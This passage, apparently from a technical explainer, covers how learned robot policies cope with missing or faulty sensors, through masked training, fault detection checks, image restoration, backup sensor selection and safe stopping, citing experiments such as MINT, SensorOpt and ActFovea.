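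A policy can also plan its actions in advance and keep following the plan when observations stop. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy, trained by imitation, that plans nearly the whole task at the start, then revises the least certain of its remaining actions whenever a new observation arrives. On ten difficult simulated tasks, it succeeded in 56 percent of episodes with complete observations and 53 percent with some missing. A version that planned only a few steps ahead and stopped to wait for each missing observation fell from 49 percent to 21 percent.

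The plan relies on the scene not changing. Zhuang and colleagues tested the full plan without revision, and it succeeded 34 percent of the time on the same ten tasks. On five other tasks where the target or an obstacle moved, it succeeded 10 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when the policy could revise its plan.

### Interrupting a camera in a simulated kitchen

In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined missing-camera training with explicit prediction. Their policies learned by imitation, as did those in the other robot-arm experiments with VLAs.

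They first built a test called MAIL-Bench, with 18 kitchen tasks and 50 scenes per task. A policy attempts each scene with working cameras. If it succeeds, it repeats the scene from the same starting state, but permanently loses one group of cameras after 30, 45 or 60 percent of its original completion time. The groups are the wrist camera, the third-person cameras mounted on the robot's base, and all cameras together. The missing images are flagged as absent, not replaced with black or frozen ones.

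This gives nine fault conditions. For each task, the score is

S = (H + M₁ + M₂ + … + M₉) / 10

where H is the share of scenes the policy completes with working cameras, and each M is the share of those scenes that it still completes under one fault. If a policy completes 40 of 50 scenes normally and 10 of those 40 after losing the wrist camera, H is 0.8 and that M is 0.25. The final score is the average over the 18 tasks.

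A less capable policy can score higher because normal success makes up only a tenth of the score. Suppose one policy completes all 50 scenes normally and 20 under every fault. Its score is (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.46. Another completes only 10 scenes normally and 6 of those under every fault, so it scores (0.2 + 9 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.56. The first would still be the better choice for a kitchen robot, since it completes more scenes both normally and under faults.

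The table gives the average M in percent for two unmodified VLAs:

| Cameras lost | π0.5, lost at 30 percent | At 45 percent | At 60 percent | GR00T N1.5, lost at 30 percent | At 45 percent | At 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 16.5 | 21.9 | 30.7 | 16.5 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Third-person | 34.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 24.7 | 28.5 | 40.7 |
| All | 3.8 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 12.4 |

An earlier loss does more damage because more of the task remains. Losing the single wrist camera was worse than losing all the third-person cameras, which agrees with the LIBERO results of Suh and colleagues. The figures for π0.5 are somewhat too low because they count as zero three tasks that it never completed even with working cameras.

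### How MINT replaces a missing view

Jiang and colleagues call their remedy MINT, which starts with masked training. All cameras work in 60 percent of training cases, the wrist camera is missing in 17 percent, the third-person cameras are missing in another 17 percent, and all cameras are missing in 6 percent. Most interruptions last until the end of the episode, and the rest are short. The network ignores a missing image, so a policy that receives no prediction can still act on its other inputs.

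During a task, MINT chooses between two ways of predicting the missing view. If the wrist camera or all cameras fail, it uses *optical flow*. It compares the last two images to find how each part of the picture was moving, then shifts the last image further in the same direction. Like extrapolating a joint angle from its last velocity, this method is weak when the arm changes direction.

If only the third-person cameras fail, MINT uses a world model to predict the missing views and a wrist image from the policy's planned actions and the latest real wrist image. The software uses the predicted wrist image only to check the world model, never as input to the policy. It compares the predicted image with the real one, because a world model that gets the wrist view wrong has probably got the rest of the scene wrong too. The comparison can miss errors outside the wrist camera's view, such as a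 misplaced bowl.

MINT withdraws a prediction for the rest of the episode as soon as it fails any check. It checks the world model's predictions for mismatch in the wrist view, implausibly large or small changes in the image, and unfamiliar inputs, and limits them to 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds. For optical flow, it checks the consistency of the shifted image and how far the robot has moved. If the wrist camera is missing, the limits are 15 centimetres of movement or 0.7 radians of rotation. The optical-flow checks begin only after 64 steps, so a poor image can influence the policy for over three seconds.

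The world model also needs about 100 trillion calculations per prediction, compared with 2.5 trillion per decision for GR00T N1.5 and 5 trillion for π0.5. It uses an extra 9.2 gibibytes of graphics memory.

### Training contributed more than prediction

MINT raised the overall MAIL-Bench score of GR00T N1.5 from 0.246 to 0.462 and that of π0.5 from 0.257 to 0.349. To separate its parts, Jiang and colleagues trained another version of GR00T for the same number of steps on the same data, but with no views missing. They also tested the MINT policy with its predictions switched off. The table gives results in percent, with M for cameras lost at 30 percent of the completion time:

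| Version of GR00T N1.5 | Success with working cameras | Wrist lost | Third-person lost | All lost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 | 24.6 |
| Ordinary extra training, with prediction | 53.2 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 7.9 | 35.1 |
| Missing-view training, no prediction | 54.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 43.8 |
| Missing-view training, with prediction (MINT) | 54.4 | 45.7 | 50.4 | 14.7 | 46.2 |

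In policies that used prediction, training with missing views added 11.1 points to the overall score. Prediction added only 2.4 points to a policy that already had that training. This gain was probably real, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 4.4 points, but the interval reflects variation between scenes, not between training runs. The rest of MINT's improvement over the original came with ordinary extra training and prediction together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

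Prediction helped most when the third-person cameras failed early, raising M by about 10 points. In that case, the world model has a real wrist image to work from. When all cameras failed at 30 percent, prediction made no clear difference.

Jiang and colleagues also tested GR00T N1.5 on a physical AgiBot G2 robot, running ten trials per task under each condition across four tasks. The version with MINT did better under every type of camera loss. Neither these trials nor MAIL-Bench measured collisions or force. This is a significant omission for a method that supplies artificial images, because substitute images sometimes made the robot arm in Suh and colleagues' study disturb more objects.

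The weakest result was for π0.5 on the five pick-and-place tasks when the wrist camera failed at 30 percent. Average M fell from 5.9 percent without MINT to 2.7 percent with it. The per-task results correspond to 11 successes in 159 scenes without MINT and 5 in 172 with it, so the decline could be chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

At that point in a pick-and-place task, the arm may not have grasped the object yet, and it needs an accurate view of the gap between fingers and object. Optical flow can only shift an old picture of that gap. The remaining cameras must still have shown enough for some grasps, because MINT raised GR00T's average M from 16 to 42 percent on the same tasks with the same fault. With the same training recipe, π0.5 evidently did not learn to guide a grasp from the other cameras. π0.5 did better when the wrist camera failed at 60 percent, with average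 M rising from 20 to 34 percent.

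## Detecting a fault, switching to a backup and stopping safely

An availability mask helps only if its flags are correct, and predicting missing readings requires identifying which ones to replace. A robot also has to detect a fault to switch to a backup in time; otherwise it keeps acting on a false reading.

### Four kinds of check

A *range check* compares each reading with fixed limits. If a knee can bend from 0 to 2 radians, its encoder should never read 4. But a dead encoder that reads zero passes the check, because zero is a possible angle.

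A *timestamp check* measures how old a reading is. If a camera delivers ten images a second and the newest is half a second old, the link has probably failed. The check catches a frozen image if the camera stamps each image when it takes it, because the frozen image's timestamp gets older. It misses the fault if software further along repeats the image and stamps each copy with the current time.

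Sensors can also check one another. Two sensors that measure the same quantity reveal a fault when they disagree, although a third may be needed to show which one is wrong. Different types of sensor can be compared too. For example, a camera image should shift when the wheel encoders report movement. However, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that combining data from several sensors can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A car could therefore lose its spare sensor without anyone noticing.

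The fourth check uses a model to predict the next reading and scores the difference:

score = (measured value − predicted value)² / normal variance of the difference

The score averages 1 when the sensor is healthy and the model is accurate, and 4 when the typical error doubles. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies this kind of score to a team of robots. The software detected extra measurement noise on one robot after 11 steps and a constant bias in another's progress after 8, then gave the affected tasks to other robots.

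The table shows what each check can detect:

| Check | Black image | Frozen image | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes, if it tests for uniform images | No | Only once the error is large |
| Timestamp | Not if black images keep arriving | Only if the stamp gives the time of capture | No |
| Comparison between sensors | Yes | Once something moves | Yes, unless both drift together |
| Prediction error | Yes | Once the model expects a change | Yes, unless the model adapts to the drift |

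### Black images, frozen images and slow drift

A black image is easy to detect because it contains almost no variation. *FPGA implementation of the procedures for video quality assessment* (2016) describes a test that divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and adds up the brightness in each. The test reports a blackout if the totals of the brightest and darkest blocks differ by less than four, so an all-white image also triggers it.

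This threshold works better for detecting a lost signal than a covered lens. If the pixels of a covered camera flicker independently by about one brightness level, the block totals vary by about eight and the test misses the fault. A higher threshold would catch it but might also flag a working camera that faces a blank wall.

A frozen image looks normal, so the software has to compare it with earlier ones to detect the fault. *A Novel No-reference Video Quality Metric for Evaluating Temporal Jerkiness* (2014) recommends looking for very small differences between successive frames, because requiring no difference is less robust. Its detector still had trouble finding freezes in two videos with mostly slow, smooth motion. A robot waiting for a person to move has the same problem, because its camera image hardly changes even when the camera works.

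A robot can test its camera by moving. For example, an arm could turn its wrist a few degrees and check whether the image shifts. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) develops this idea with software that predicts how each possible control input would change the results of reliability tests under each suspected fault. The software then searches for the inputs that best distinguish the most likely faults. The test movement must be safe even if the camera is broken.

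Slow drift is hard to detect because each error is small compared with normal noise. Suppose a gyroscope's error normally has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the software checks 50 independent errors a second against a reliable prediction. The sensor then develops a constant extra error of 0.5 units. The table gives average waiting times for normally distributed noise:

| Alarm limit for one reading | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the extra error |
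|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 units | 10 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 6 units | 117 days | 12 days |

No limit in the table gives both quick detection and few false alarms. Averaging the last 400 errors (eight seconds of data) does much better. The standard deviation of the average is 0.05 units, so an alarm limit of 0.3 units is again six standard deviations. The average typically reaches that limit about five seconds after the drift begins.

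*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) found a similar benefit with simulated overheating in ship motors. The researchers tuned each detector to give about one false alarm in 11 years. A fixed limit of 130 °C was the most accurate, but two methods that accumulate small deviations from the predicted temperature typically raised the alarm 26 to 42 minutes earlier.

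Such methods need a prediction that does not follow the faulty sensor. Engineers often let a model adapt as a machine ages, but a model that adapts to a drifting gyroscope will gradually treat the drift as normal.

### Detecting a fault from the policy's actions

A monitor can also look for a fault's effect on the policy. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, fitted a simple model to the commands of a learned walking policy on a simulated Go2. The model expresses each joint command as a regular gait plus a correction, then divides the correction among the policy's inputs. If a correction is unusual for that point in the stride, the software calculates which sensor contributed most to the abnormality.

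The software then repairs that sensor's reading. If the reading normally varies over a stride, the software replaces it with the usual value for that point in the stride. For most other readings, it estimates a constant error and subtracts it.

Ziegler and colleagues tested 20 types of fault, including stuck readings, drift and dropout, in 640 runs of 20 seconds each. The monitor raised an alarm in 454 of these runs and in none of 64 fault-free runs. The robot walked successfully in 382 of the faulty runs with repair and 259 without it. A simpler detector, which counted readings far from their normal value for that point in the stride, never raised an alarm at the one threshold tested.

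These results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose some of the faults after seeing that an early version of the method handled them well. The monitor also could not raise an alarm until 5.5 seconds into a run, although every fault was present from the start. When the researchers specified which sensor was faulty and had the software begin the repair immediately, the robot walked successfully in 451 runs.

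A monitor can also detect failure without identifying its cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which checks whether a policy's successive plans agree and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Sentinel detected over 97 percent of previously unknown failures in policies trained by imitation. Such an alarm can trigger a stop, but it does not show which sensor to replace.

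### False alarms and misses

There were no false alarms in 64 runs, but the runs lasted only 21 minutes in total. The result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.7 percent per run, or about ten an hour.

When faults are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a fault, and a detector catches 71 percent of faults, as Ziegler and colleagues' did, but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of healthy runs. In 100,000 runs, it would raise 71 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be real.

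Acting on them may still be sensible. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

If an unhandled fault does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a fault exceeds about 2 percent. A needless stop delays a robot arm by a few seconds but could cause a collision on a motorway, so the same detector needs a different alarm threshold in each setting.

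*Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) describes a case where false alarms and missed faults both have fairly minor consequences. A false alarm causes an unnecessary emergency stop and a new plan, while a miss mainly delays detection, because the software checks the scene again within about 150 milliseconds. Repeated checks help less with a frozen image, which can pass the same test every time.

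Repeated checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, limit the total risk over a whole run. Their monitor uses a learned danger score B, which should not rise on average while the robot behaves as expected. An evidence score M starts at 1, and after each step the monitor updates it:

new M = old M × (1 + λ × increase in B)

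Before each step, the monitor sets the factor λ, which controls how strongly the monitor reacts. If B is not rising on average, M has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20 during a run, however often the monitor checks. If B rises by 0.02 a step and λ is 10, M grows by 20 percent a step and passes 20 after 17 steps.

Cao and colleagues tested a fault monitor on π0.5 with faults that rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand. They lowered the alarm limit early in each run to catch faults sooner, which meant permitting a higher risk of false alarms. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the joint brakes. The arm left its permitted area in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. With a constant alarm limit, it left in 40. Sometimes the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

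The experiment did not include sensor faults, which could disable the monitor. If the monitor calculates B from frozen readings, B stops changing and M stays the same, so the alarm never goes off.

### Repairing a corrupted image

After detecting a bad image, software can try to restore it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this with X-VLA in *LIBERO-MAX*, a set of robot-arm tests. They used 300 cases in which noise and black patches appeared in the camera images partway through a task.

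The researchers compared three treatments: no restoration, constant restoration and restoration only when a quality check found a problem. For each treatment and case, they ran the task once without the new fault and once with it, repeating the same actions until the fault began. This gave 900 pairs of runs. The table shows success rates in percent:

| Restoration | Without the new fault | With the new fault |
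|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 40.7 |
| Constant | 68.3 | 47.3 |
| After a quality check | 67.0 | 47.7 |

The restoration software fills black patches from the surrounding pixels and smooths noise. Under the fault, checked restoration turned 33 failures into successes but 12 successes into failures, a net gain of 21 cases in 300. The fault still reduced the success rate by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without restoration.

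The quality check had no clear effect on success compared with constant restoration, but it was faster without the new fault, averaging 9 milliseconds compared with 15. With the fault, both took about 49 milliseconds.

The check looks for noise or for black rectangles that cover at least 3.5 percent of the image, but it discards any estimate of the black area above 30 percent. A completely black image has no noise and exceeds that limit, so by these rules it would pass as normal. A clean frozen image would also pass. A robot would need separate checks for black and frozen images.

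### Choosing backup sensors on a budget

A backup sensor can supply the measurements that a dead sensor missed and restoration cannot recover. Backups cost money, so Nüßlein and colleagues developed SensorOpt (December 2024), an algorithm that chooses which of a trained policy's sensors to duplicate.

Each sensor i fails at the start of an episode with probability d_i and then reads zero until the end. A backup for it costs c_i. The task is to choose the set of backups that gives the highest expected return without exceeding a total budget C. With 17 sensors, there are 131,072 possible combinations of failures, far too many to test separately. SensorOpt therefore considers only episodes with at most two failures:

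1. It runs the policy with every sensor working, with each sensor missing and with each pair missing. For 17 sensors, this means 153 combinations with missing sensors.
2. It averages the returns, weighted by the probability of each combination, to estimate the expected return.
3. It repeats the calculation with a backup for sensor i, which changes that sensor's failure probability from d_i to d_i². The increase in return is the gain Δ_i.
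4. It calculates how far the gain from backing up sensors i and j together differs from Δ_i + Δ_j, and calls this difference Δ_ij.

SensorOpt then looks for the backups that maximise

Σ x_i Δ_i + Σ x_i x_j Δ_ij

where x_i is one if sensor i gets a backup and zero otherwise, and the second sum counts each pair once. This is a *quadratic program* because it multiplies the choices in pairs. A large penalty discourages sets that exceed the budget.

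The pair term can be negative or positive. Suppose two sensors each fail 20 percent of the time, and the return is 100 if at least one works and 0 otherwise. Adding a backup for one sensor raises the expected return from 96 to 99.2, a gain of 3.2. Backing up both raises it to 99.84, a gain of 3.84. This is 2.56 less than the sum of the two separate gains, so the pair term is −2.56. If the policy instead needs both sensors, the expected return is 64 without backups, 76.8 with one and 92.16 with two. Each backup alone adds 12.8 and both together add 28.16, so the pair term is +2.56.

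Nüßlein and colleagues prove that the budget problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They use Tabu Search, which improves a solution through small changes and avoids undoing recent ones. It usually finds good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best.

To save test episodes, SensorOpt runs each combination twice, then repeatedly tests the one whose average return changed most after its latest episode. On five tasks, this estimated the returns more accurately than dividing the same number of episodes equally among them. However, a combination whose first two returns happen to be similar may not be tested again for a long time.

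### What the backups gained

For each of the eight benchmark tasks and the simulated robot arm, which has to lift a cube, the researchers drew ten problems with random failure probabilities, costs and budgets. The table gives average returns:

| Task | No backups | SensorOpt's choice | Backups for every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 424.0 | 493.3 | 498.7 |
| Acrobot | −91.38 | −86.73 | −83.01 |
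| LunarLander | 200.1 | 241.5 | 249.5 |
| Hopper | 1979 | 2674 | 3221 |
| HalfCheetah | 8119 | 9643 | 10711 |
| Walker2D | 2402 | 3388 | 4097 |
| BipedalWalker | 160.2 | 215.5 | 273.0 |
| Swimmer | 272.6 | 329.6 | 341.7 |
| Robot arm | 22.27 | 29.41 | 30.41 |

On Hopper, the backups SensorOpt chose provided 56 percent of the gain from duplicating every sensor, which would have exceeded the budget. On the robot arm, they provided 88 percent. For the first four tasks, the researchers could also try every possible set of backups, and SensorOpt's choices matched the best average return each time.

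Those four tasks have the fewest sensors, which makes it safer to ignore episodes with three or more failures. If each of 11 sensors fails 20 percent of the time, at most two fail in 62 percent of episodes. With 17 sensors, the share is only about 31 percent:

0.8¹⁷ + 17 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁶ + 136 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁵ = 0.31

SensorOpt's estimate then leaves out 69 percent of episodes, generally the worst ones, so the estimated return will usually be too high. The ranking of backup sets may still be right, but it can be wrong when sensors overlap. If three sensors measure the same distance and the policy needs only one, losing any two does no harm. SensorOpt would therefore estimate no benefit from duplicating any of them, even though all three would sometimes fail together.

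The best choice of backups also depends on the policy. Nüßlein and colleagues used ordinary policies, which can react badly when a missing reading is set to zero. Masked training could make some backups unnecessary, so it makes sense to train the policy to handle missing sensors before choosing the backups.

### How much a backup reduces the risk

Squaring the failure probability assumes that the two sensors fail independently and that the system always switches to the one that works. The table shows what happens to a 20 percent failure rate when these assumptions don't hold:

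| Situation | Calculation | Chance of losing the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.2 | 20 percent |
| Independent backup, every fault detected | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4 percent |
| Independent backup, 80 percent of faults detected | 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) | 7.2 percent |
| Every fault detected, a tenth of failures hit both sensors | 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.18 | About 5.2 percent |
| Both problems | 0.02 + 0.18 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18) | About 8.2 percent |

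In the third row, the system loses the measurement if it misses the first sensor's fault, or if it detects the fault but the backup has also failed. A missed fault is often more dangerous, because the policy keeps acting on a false reading and nothing triggers a stop.

Shared causes of failure matter more when sensors are reliable. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 1,000 runs fail together once in a million. If a tenth of failures affect both sensors, they fail together about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often. Making each sensor more reliable then helps much less than separating the causes of failure.

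Identical cameras side by side are especially prone to common-cause failures because they are exposed to the same dust and low sun, and sometimes share a power supply, a cable or a software bug. Placing them further apart helps against a splash of mud but not against a dust storm. Possenti and colleagues note that research on sensor faults has rarely covered several faults at once. They released a toolkit with 94 simulated faults for cameras, lidar and radar, which includes combined faults.

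A backup can also fail before anyone needs it. If it has a 1 percent chance of breaking each month and engineers test it once a year, it is broken about 6 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.5 percent.

### Continuing, slowing down or handing over

When no backup can restore the measurement, the safest response depends on what the robot is doing. Continuing is reasonable if the remaining sensors provide enough information and the policy has trained without the missing sensor. For a walking robot, continuing is often better than stopping abruptly, as Cassie's results without shin sensors suggest.

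Slowing down is a good response to an uncertain alarm because it reduces the possible harm without giving up the task. If a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, its software needs half a second to confirm a fault, and it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it travels 70 centimetres before it stops. At half the speed, it travels 30 centimetres.

A backup controller must be able to cope with the robot's situation when it takes over. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for the G1 humanoid that predicts whether a separate balancing policy could return the robot to a steady stand within three seconds (*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*). It hands control to that policy when recovery is becoming doubtful or the robot is in an unfamiliar state. To find the limits of recovery, the researchers trained another policy to push the simulated robot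 into unfamiliar states that it might still survive.

In simulation, they tested a walking policy with heavy sensor noise and sensor blackouts. When nothing pushed the robot, it fell in 35.0 percent of trials without the monitor and 10.6 percent with it. The monitor stepped in during 93 percent of trials, so much of the improvement probably came from making the robot stand still instead of letting the faulty policy walk. With a healthy walking policy and no pushes, the monitor never stepped in.

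Under the strongest pushes, a confident prediction of failure came on average 0.58 seconds before the healthy robot's body hit the ground. That may be enough time for the robot to brace for the fall, but not for a person to take over.

The monitor needs 69 numbers about the robot's body. On the physical robot, software has to estimate some of these, such as speed and height, from its onboard sensors. A broken joint encoder could therefore give wrong inputs to the walking policy, the monitor and the balancing policy at the same time. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real G1 but did not measure how often it prevented a fall there.

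### When and how to stop

Stopping is simplest for a robot arm with brakes, but the software first has to decide whether the task can continue. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that compares movement in the camera images with joint readings and recent commands. If the arm has moved but the image has not changed as expected, the image is probably old. If the arm has not moved either, it may just have paused.

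ActFovea was tested with π0 in 2,000 simulated episodes for each type of fault. When all camera images were three frames old, the policy succeeded in 76.2 percent of episodes without protection and 86.0 percent with ActFovea. A simpler safeguard stopped the arm whenever an image was old or repeated. It reduced success to zero because the delay never ended, even though slightly old images can still be useful.

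When the images froze permanently, ActFovea stopped the arm in all 2,000 episodes. After it detected the freeze, the arm took two more small actions on average, compared with 259 when the researchers disabled the stopping function. With no fault, the success rate was 93.8 percent, close to the 93.0 percent without ActFovea, so false alarms did little harm.

Yu and colleagues call the stop a "safe failure", meaning only that the arm suppresses its motion. They do not guarantee that the arm avoids a collision, and the test did not measure contact or force. The arm's joint readings also stayed correct during the test. If those readings froze along with the images, the two would still match, and the software would have to detect that neither changed in response to its commands.

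ActFovea keeps the gripper in its previous state during a stop, so an arm carrying a cup does not drop it. Other robots need more than a stop command to shut down safely. Skand Peri and colleagues point out that safely shutting down a robot like Cassie, which falls over if its motors lose power during a squat, is itself a difficult control problem. Cassie would need a separate policy that lowers its body or brings it to a stable stance before the power goes off.

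A fallback also has to work without the failed sensor. A robot that loses its only camera cannot use a fallback that looks for a clear place to stop, but it might be able to brake along a path it checked before the fault. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a single sensing failure can undermine both the decision to move and the plan for stopping. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback with the same faults that trigger it, starting from the speeds and positions the robot reaches in normal use.

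The fallback must also finish in time:

time to detect + time to switch + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

If this condition fails at full speed, the robot has to move more slowly before any fault occurs, or stay farther from people.

The software must also decide when to resume work, because an intermittent sensor may recover and then fail again. If it switches back at the first good reading, the robot can alternate between two controllers, with a jolt each time. ActFovea resumes only after enough fresh images have arrived. *Physical AI* says the robot must also check that the area is clear, its load is stable and the original goal still makes sense. If the robot cannot confirm all three, it should ask for help or end the task.
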